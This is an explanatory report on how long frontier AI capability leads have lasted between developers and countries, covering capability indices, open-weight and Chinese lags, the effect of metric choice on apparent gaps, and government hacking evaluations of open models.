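# How long AI capability leads last, and what could bring back large gaps

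## What is a capability lead, and what counts as near-parity?

A capability lead is the distance between the best AI system of one developer, or one country, and the best system of another on the same date. The systems compared here are general-purpose models, which are large neural networks that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are some months behind. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. Most published figures cover only the public frontier, because outsiders can test only the systems that companies let them test.

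Near-parity means that several developers are so close that first place changes hands often and leads last weeks or a few months. No one has set a threshold in points or days, so it has to be judged by how often the leader changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped one widely used index for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and that was a real lead by any reasonable standard. The period after an Anthropic model displaced it counts as near-parity, because The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader in that time, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

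Human votes give similar results. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote on which model does better, and their votes are converted into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the March 2026 ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Under the standard chess rating formula, a model with a 22-point lead, like Anthropic's over OpenAI, should win about 53 votes in 100.

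### Whose lead over whom

People often make claims about "the gap" in AI without saying whose gap they mean. At least three comparisons are in use, and they measure different things.

One comparison is between the leading companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a general index of ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable was ahead on software engineering. This comparison is relevant to which firm, if any, could pull away from the rest.

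Another comparison is between closed and open-weight models. A company runs a closed model on its own machines and sells access to it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so this comparison helps show how soon nobody will be able to control who uses an ability. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January.

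The last comparison is between the United States and China. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. American developers built every frontier model in that period, so the two countries were not at near-parity in the sense used here, even when the gap was smallest.

People confuse the last two comparisons because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. But Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI has released open-weight ones. The averages also start at different times, one in 2026 and the other in 2023, which explains much of the difference between "four months" and "seven months." That difference therefore doesn't show that open models are ahead of Chinese ones.

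### How benchmarks become an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with known answers. It works well only for models that score in the middle of its range, because models of different ability can all score 0% or all score 100%. Models improve so fast that they pass through this middle range quickly, so any single benchmark is a poor measure of a lead that lasts years.

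The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which borrows from the statistics of school testing, where pupils sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. Each model gets one number for capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

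expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain the recorded scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models' scores link those tests. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

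A benchmark's slope affects how large a lead looks by a good deal. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML and a puzzle test called ARC-AGI. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same ten-point gap looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

The index's scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete.

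Each score also has a margin of error, and at near-parity the margins are much larger than the differences between scores. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, with 162.5 points against 161.7. The 90% ranges were about 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5 and 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro. This counts as a change of leader, but the ranges overlap so much that the order is quite uncertain.

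### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A capability lead can be measured in units of ability, such as index points, or in time. The first measure is called a capability gap. The second is called a calendar lag, and it is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag as the time between the first closed model passing a given benchmark score and the first open model passing the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. This shows how old a capability was when the follower reached it, but nobody can yet measure how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

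The faster the leader is improving, the fewer months of lag a given gap in ability represents. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared, compared with six points a year for models without that training. A seven-point gap is 14 months of progress at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. If the leader speeds up, a follower can therefore fall further behind in ability while its lag in months gets shorter.

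Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. It is easy to mistake for the lag, and it can be much longer or shorter. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI rivalry, shows why. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion, meaning the spread of the leader's methods and results, closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap G remains. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

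T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose a follower starts 100 units behind the leader. Each month, diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4 units. The follower would catch up in six months if it kept its starting speed, but it slows down as there is less left to copy. Almost a third of the gap remains after six months, and the follower catches up only after 12. In Gan's fuller model, where research also speeds up over time, a follower with a six-month lag again needs 12 months, but one with the same lag and as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4.

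The three measures can even move in three different directions at once. Suppose both sides agree to stop improving their systems, while their data centres keep growing. Gan gives the catch-up times for a follower that secretly restarts at various dates, and the lags follow from the definition:

| Months into the joint pause | Capability gap (start = 100) | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
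| 0 | 100 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 100 | 18 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 100 | 30 months | 5.7 months |

The gap stays the same because nobody is advancing. The lag grows because more time has passed since the leader was at the follower's level. Catch-up time shrinks because the follower will have far more computing power when it restarts than it had before. The leader's position therefore gets worse each month, even though the lag alone would suggest it was getting safer. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan takes the six and 12 months from a published scenario, but the measures diverge whenever computing power grows while the frontier is frozen.

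### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Many companies don't publish the figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two ways for outsiders to estimate it. They can count the operations that the model's design and data imply, or calculate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Training compute is expensive, and a follower cannot copy it.

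Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The name is a little misleading, since better training data may account for much of the fall. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 126 on the index, while DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) took a fifth as much and scores 146. Estimates of the pace vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a sixfold reduction each year. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with a plausible range from two to 50, though Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day.

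Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If better methods halve the compute needed for the same job, effective compute doubles, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) defines it, even without any new chips. If a leader trains with four times the follower's compute and its methods are three times as efficient, it has a 12-fold lead in effective compute. With raw compute growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute at the frontier grows about 25-fold a year, so a 12-fold lead equals roughly nine months of growth at the frontier. If the follower copies the methods, only the fourfold lead in training compute remains, which equals about five months.

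This arithmetic assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which is probably false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A follower that copies such a method but trains on fewer chips benefits less from it than the leader does.

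### Why the durability of leads matters

If leads stay short, several companies and probably more than one country will have similarly strong systems, and each will limit what the others can do. If one developer pulls far ahead, it may gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

The length of a lead also limits how long its holder can be careful without losing it. A company can stop to study a worrying model for as long as its catch-up time, but after that a rival, possibly a less careful one, has the strongest system. In Gan's model, a leader that only slows down also uses up catch-up time if the gap shrinks, even if the follower never passes it.

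The size of a lead also affects regulation. If three companies are years ahead of everyone else, a government can cover the most dangerous systems by regulating only those three, but if followers are months behind, the rules will have to reach foreign developers and people running downloaded models within months. Epoch AI warns in an essay that if efficiency gains are large and easy to copy, novices will be able to afford to train models that can help them make biological weapons soon after frontier models can do so.

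### Will leads erode or compound?

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) states two opposed expectations about early advantages. One is that they wear away because rivals can also invest, imitate and reallocate resources. History supports this view. A companion essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, recounts how Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both fell to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. DeepSeek-R1 looked like a faster example of the same process when, in January 2025, a Chinese company working under American export controls appeared to match frontier American models at a fraction of the cost.

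The other view is that AI is an exception because, unlike earlier technologies such as the loom, it can help design its successor. If a strong AI system speeds up that research, the developer who is ahead also moves faster, and a small lead grows. The *Decisive Economic Advantage* essay also describes slower feedback loops, in which wide use of a model yields data for improving it, or income from AI pays for more chips. It distinguishes being ahead from pulling further ahead, a distinction missing from many arguments about AI races.

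Neither side can settle the question with historical evidence. The historical cases all involve technologies that people had to improve themselves, and Britain's lead, though it eroded, lasted for decades, long enough to matter. The case for compounding rests on a mechanism that has yet to produce a runaway lead, and a follower a few months behind will have its own automated researchers a few months later. The main disagreement is over whether the feedback inside the leading developer will be faster than the spread of its methods to everyone else.

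## How close are the leading developers, and how long have leads lasted?

GPT-4 had the longest lead on record. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and no model passed it on the Epoch Capabilities Index until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 352 days later. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, and none of them led for 100 days. OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84 and GPT-5 at 61. The median lead was about seven weeks.

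To get these figures, the researchers went through the models in order of release, kept each one that beat every earlier score, and counted the days until the next one that did. Any increase counted, so Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, even though both scores have a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI expects that several leads would lengthen "moderately" if only statistically significant changes counted. GPT-4's might lengthen a lot. The first later leader whose 90% range lies wholly above GPT-4's is o1-mini, released in September 2024. Requiring that the ranges not overlap is stricter than the usual significance test, but this result means that GPT-4's lead could have ended at almost any time between February and September 2024.

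The record also uses today's estimates of old models, which may differ from what people believed at the time. It has no scores from before 2023, so an earlier model such as GPT-3 may have led for longer, though Epoch AI thinks this unlikely.

### Models and companies

A company often takes first place from itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, it displaced GPT-5, and nothing changed in the race between companies. Eight of the 17 changes were like this. The picture looks quite different if a company's successive leading models count as a single reign, as in this table, which follows the release dates and scores that Epoch AI publishes:

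| Company in first place | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
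| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | | |

In the eight completed reigns after GPT-4's, developers held first place for a median of 11 weeks, compared with seven for single models. First place kept returning to OpenAI, which held it for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. Three of OpenAI's reigns lasted six or seven months, which is rather long for near-parity, so the seven-week figure alone makes the contest look more open than it has been.

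But during the longest of those leads, from April to November 2025, OpenAI's best rival was never more than three and a half points behind. That gap is about three months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year.

Even the most recent change in which company leads is uncertain. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which shifts old scores slightly. In the estimate used for the table above, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in June 2026, but in the estimate Epoch AI used for its analysis of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead by 0.3 points.

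Larger margins have not lasted long either. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it was 7.5 points above the best model from any other company, a lead equal to more than six months of average progress. DeepSeek-R1 cut the margin to three points within five weeks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro closed it within 98 days. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points above Anthropic's best model, or about five months of average progress. The two models' 90% ranges did not overlap, but Anthropic caught up within 47 days.

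Five months of progress appeared in 47 days because companies release their progress in jumps. Anthropic had very probably done most of the work on Claude Fable 5 by April. The public scores therefore exaggerate how far ahead a company is just after a release and how far behind it is just before its next one.

### The standings in 2026

At the start of August 2026, two companies were close together at the top of the index, and everyone else was some way behind. The table uses Epoch AI's scores. The last column shows the calendar lag, which is the time since the frontier first rose above each developer's best score.

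| Developer | Best model | Score (90% range) | Points behind | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 7.9 | 7.7 |
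| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 10.5 | 8.4 |

On this index, only Anthropic and OpenAI were near parity in August, although people who talk about near-parity usually mean four or five American companies. Two Chinese companies were ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. The order from third place down is uncertain because most of those ranges overlap. Google's position also partly reflects timing, since its best entry dated from February and its later entries all came from Flash and Gemma, its lines of smaller models.

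OpenAI led again by September, when GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. That gap equals about seven weeks of average progress and is well within the margin of error. As of December, the flagship models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, so the August table is out of date, probably most of all for Google.

The leading developers have been closer in human voters' ratings than on Epoch AI's index. In the March 2026 Arena ratings that Stanford HAI published, Anthropic was first and xAI second, with a gap so small that voters should prefer Anthropic's model only about 51% of the time. On Epoch AI's index, xAI's best model that month was more than six points behind OpenAI's. Voters may be unable to tell such strong models apart in a short conversation, but other measures also give conflicting results.

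### From points to months

There are two ways to convert a gap in points into a lag in months, and they can give very different answers. The quick way is to divide the gap by the frontier's average rate of improvement. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of 8 points behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch AI's own figure for the same period is four months.

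The published figure of four is an average of daily lags. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time between the two dates.

A lot depends on the meaning of "significantly." Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead of a closed one in at least 5% of these re-estimates. An open model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

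On 1 May 2026, for example, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.0 points, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.7.

- Dividing the gap of 10.7 points by 14 points a year gives a lag of about nine months.
- The frontier rose above 151.0 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.1 points. That gives 5.4 months.
- If Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of the re-estimates, it counts as level with it. The date then moves to 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag falls to 4.6 months.

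The first answer is much larger because the frontier had recently been rising at nearly twice its average speed. It rose more than 11 points between mid-November and the end of April, so gaining 10.7 points took much less time than usual.

For most purposes, six months seems a better summary of the open models' lag than four. The four-month rule resolves every uncertainty in the follower's favor, so it is useful for estimating the earliest date at which open models might have caught up, but not the date they probably did. Date-matching with plain scores can also give short lags, though. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so the frontier was already well ahead.

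### Has the open-weight lag grown?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the open models' average lag since January 2023 was about three months, or 7 points on its index. Its figure for early 2026 was four months and 8 points, and it described the gap as widening slightly.

That is weak evidence that the gap has widened. October's more exact figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3, and the range for the gap in points was 0 to 14. Four months and 8 points are well within these ranges. The researchers also changed their method, averaging the lag over levels of ability in October and over days in May.

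The gap has also varied widely around the average. By Epoch AI's ratings, there was almost no gap in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model. Then OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and o1-mini reopened the gap within a day.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Leading closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead of open models than the public one.

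### The Chinese lag

The average Chinese lag of seven months covers 2023 to December 2025, when the data in Epoch AI's analysis end. Two models count as equal here if their scores are within one point, which is a different rule from the one for open models.

The longest lag, 14 months, is the time it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 did so in May 2024. Since the first reasoning models the lags have been shorter. The table lists every model that has led the index since then and that a Chinese model had passed by early August 2026, going by the scores from Epoch AI:

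| American model | Release date | First Chinese model with a higher score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 4.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
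| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The lag fell sharply between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, grew during 2025, and has shrunk again since. The last two years show no obvious steady trend, and the newest lag is no shorter than DeepSeek-R1's in January 2025. The ten lags average six and a half months, close to Epoch AI's older figure.

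Many people thought China had caught up with the United States in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building web pages and other things that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

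Other estimates ranged from two to 12 months. An article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), quotes Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Arena, who thought open models, especially Chinese ones, might now be only two to three months behind, down from six to nine. It also cites an unnamed Anthropic executive, who that same week put the company's lead over its Chinese competitors at six to 12 months. The blogger thezvi guessed six months, and at least four, in *On Kimi K3*.

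Epoch AI's index puts the lag near the middle of this range. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, above GPT-5.3 Codex, which was then 5.3 months old, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then 4.4 months old. The 90% range for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier had passed the lower score 7.1 months before Kimi K3 came out and the upper one 2.8 months before, so the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months, even before allowing for error in the American scores. That is consistent with Stoica's figure of three months and thezvi's of six, but not with Fedasiuk's claim that China had caught up or with a lag of 12 months.

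Kimi K3 compares less well with DeepSeek-R1 when the gap is measured in points rather than months. DeepSeek-R1 was 3.0 points behind the frontier when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind. Each month of lag contained more progress (the remaining months "are denser now," as thezvi wrote) because the frontier had been moving faster in the months before Kimi K3.

One other measure did show the Chinese lag at a record low before Kimi K3 came out. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese performance shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. But on Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was about nine points behind in June, roughly the same as in December. A percentage shortfall depends on which tests are included and has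 no obvious equivalent in months.

### Lags in particular skills

An average over many benchmarks can hide a skill in which the trailing developer is much weaker. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding but solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics.

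Government testers have concentrated on hacking because criminals can use an open model that is good at it as soon as it is released. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short, narrow tasks, but only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to 10 months for earlier open models.

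Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found a large gap. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI (2026) reports that this model also performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on the general index, but evidently not at hacking.

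The newest estimates date from the autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one from October 2026, in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests only. The difference between this and the British figure doesn't show that the lag has grown, because the tests and models are different. Another estimate, from September, concerns spatial reasoning. Researchers showed models photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and asked about its assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, and open models were about seven months behind. Both lags are close to the six months that open models needed to match closed ones outright on the general index, and clearly longer than the better-known figure of four months.

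## Does the size of the gap depend on how it is measured?

Yes, and the choice of measure can determine whether a gap seems to be closing or growing. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose training spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. The researchers assume that better chips and algorithms reach everyone, so even the fixed budget buys more effective compute each year. At growth rates taken from earlier research, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year for the first developer and nearly fourfold for the second.

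What happens to the difference between their scores in the long run depends on the score. Fogelson and colleagues call a score "meek" if the difference always shrinks to zero, so that developers with small budgets eventually inherit the earth. They call it "mighty" if it doesn't. More exactly, let P(C) be the score of a model trained with effective compute C. P has to be smooth, and it must never fall as compute rises. It is meek if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting amount C₀,

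P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On a mighty metric the gap doesn't have to widen. It may just settle at some size above zero.

### Scores with and without a ceiling

When a score has a ceiling, the gap between two developers' scores eventually closes, however much faster the leader's compute grows. Both scores rise towards the same ceiling. The richer developer gets close to it sooner and then has almost nothing left to gain, while the poorer one keeps climbing. Most benchmarks run from 0% to 100%, so scores on them will converge even if the follower isn't catching up in any other sense.

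A score without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see why, take the logarithm of each developer's compute, which is t log b + log C₀ for the leader and t log a + log C₀ for the follower. These numbers move apart without limit, but the ratio between them settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio into a difference, so the gap settles at a constant, log(log b / log a). A score has to grow more slowly than log log C for the gap to disappear. (The proof also assumes that the score doesn't keep switching between faster and slower growth relative to log log C.)

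If compute C rose from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP, log log C would rise only from 4.05 to 4.75. Hardly any measure grows that slowly, so if two developers' compute grows at different rates, the gap between them will usually widen on a score without a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an example, since its scale is roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. The two developers would move steadily apart on the index while converging on every benchmark that goes into it. Epoch AI could keep measuring the gap only by adding harder benchmarks.

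The theorems are about the long run, and they assume that the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. If the follower always had a fifth of the leader's compute, the gap on a scale like Epoch AI's would stay the same. The leader may also keep its best methods secret, which slows the follower down, although the result for scores with a ceiling holds as long as some progress is shared. A scale with no ceiling in theory can also have one in practice. Fogelson and colleagues note that in some board games, a program's rating levels off as it gets more computation per move.

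### How a one-point gap becomes a large one

Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and another gets it right 99% of the time. On a test of single steps they look tied. But if a task needs many steps, and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the per-step rate multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Steps in the task | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step | Gap in points |
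|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 |
| 69 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 23 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 5 |

The gap is small on short tasks because both models nearly always succeed, and on very long tasks because both nearly always fail. A benchmark of 300-step tasks would understate the difference even more than one of ten-step tasks.

The length of task that a model can complete is a measure without this problem. If the error rate per step is ε, a model succeeds with probability q on tasks of n steps, where

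n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

If each step succeeds independently, a model with a 98% success rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% per step, the task can be about 69 steps long. Each time the error rate halves, the task length roughly doubles, and this can continue without limit even though the per-step success rate can rise by only one more percentage point. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

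This example assumes that the steps are independent and that the models never repair a mistake. Real models often repair their mistakes, so real gaps may grow less steeply with task length. Still, the British government's tests of the open model GLM-5.2 fit the pattern, since its lag was longer on extended simulated attacks than on short hacking tasks.

The right measure depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who work with coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, and will find less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and will keep gaining from the stronger model.

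The researchers also apply both measures to a single trend, the growth in the length of software task that models complete half the time. Their two developers start level in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The table follows from the constants they publish, and adds the calendar lag:

| Date | Gap in success on one-hour tasks | Gap in task length | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 22 points | 42 minutes | 11 months |
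| September 2026 | 34 points | 5 hours | 19 months |
| March 2029 | 19 points | 118 hours | 32 months |
| March 2033 | 3 points | 14,000 hours | 54 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and they use an older estimate of the pace of progress, in which task length doubles every seven months. But they show how someone watching success rates on one-hour tasks could conclude that the follower had nearly caught up by 2033, when it was further behind than ever on the other two measures. The gap in success rates also grows before it shrinks. Fogelson and colleagues say this happens on every meek metric, so even a gap that must eventually close can grow for years.

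Unlike both gaps, the lag is the same whether or not the scale has a ceiling, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the date on which the leader passed a given level. The lag still depends on which tasks are in the test, and near a ceiling, where scores bunch together, small errors can shift it by months.

### Is the Chinese gap 3% or 44 points?

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the Chinese shortfall fell from 6% in June to about 3% in October. It had been 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the scores behind the 3% figure. On LiveBench, a set of tests scored out of 100, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and the best Anthropic model got 83.4.

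A shortfall like this can shrink a lot even if the weaker model doesn't catch up in capability. Suppose two models score 51 and 60, a shortfall of 15%. If both improve by the same amount, under the formula Epoch AI uses to relate scores to capability, the stronger one scores 86 when the weaker one reaches 81, and the shortfall is 6%. The starting scores are only an example, and the 3% shortfall is smaller than 6%, so there may have been some real catching up too. But the ceiling on scores could account for most of the fall.

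The percentage also depends heavily on the test. China Daily cites Stanford's estimate that the best American model was ahead by only 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figures were several times higher. Joining the two estimates into one trend would give the misleading impression that the gap tripled by May and then shrank.

By contrast, Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking tests in July. The British and American institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was wider still at the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. CAISI reports that the leading models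 reached this stage in 20 of 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable models. The gap looks smaller when measured by average progress than by completed attacks, because a model can do most of the steps and still fail.

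These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results include capabilities that users can't fully access in the public versions.

Both hacking tests have ceilings, as LiveBench does, but in July no model was near the top of ExploitBench. Since then, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has reported a score of 100% for the model it announces. The leader can no longer gain points on ExploitBench, so the measured gap can only shrink, even if the leader becomes much better at hacking.

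The same gap looks ordinary when measured in months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire infers from the joint evaluation that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in hacking. This is within the three-to-seven-month range for the same model on Epoch AI's general index. A 44-point gap is compatible with a six-month lag if frontier models improved very fast at hacking in those months.

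### When models tie on an index but not at work

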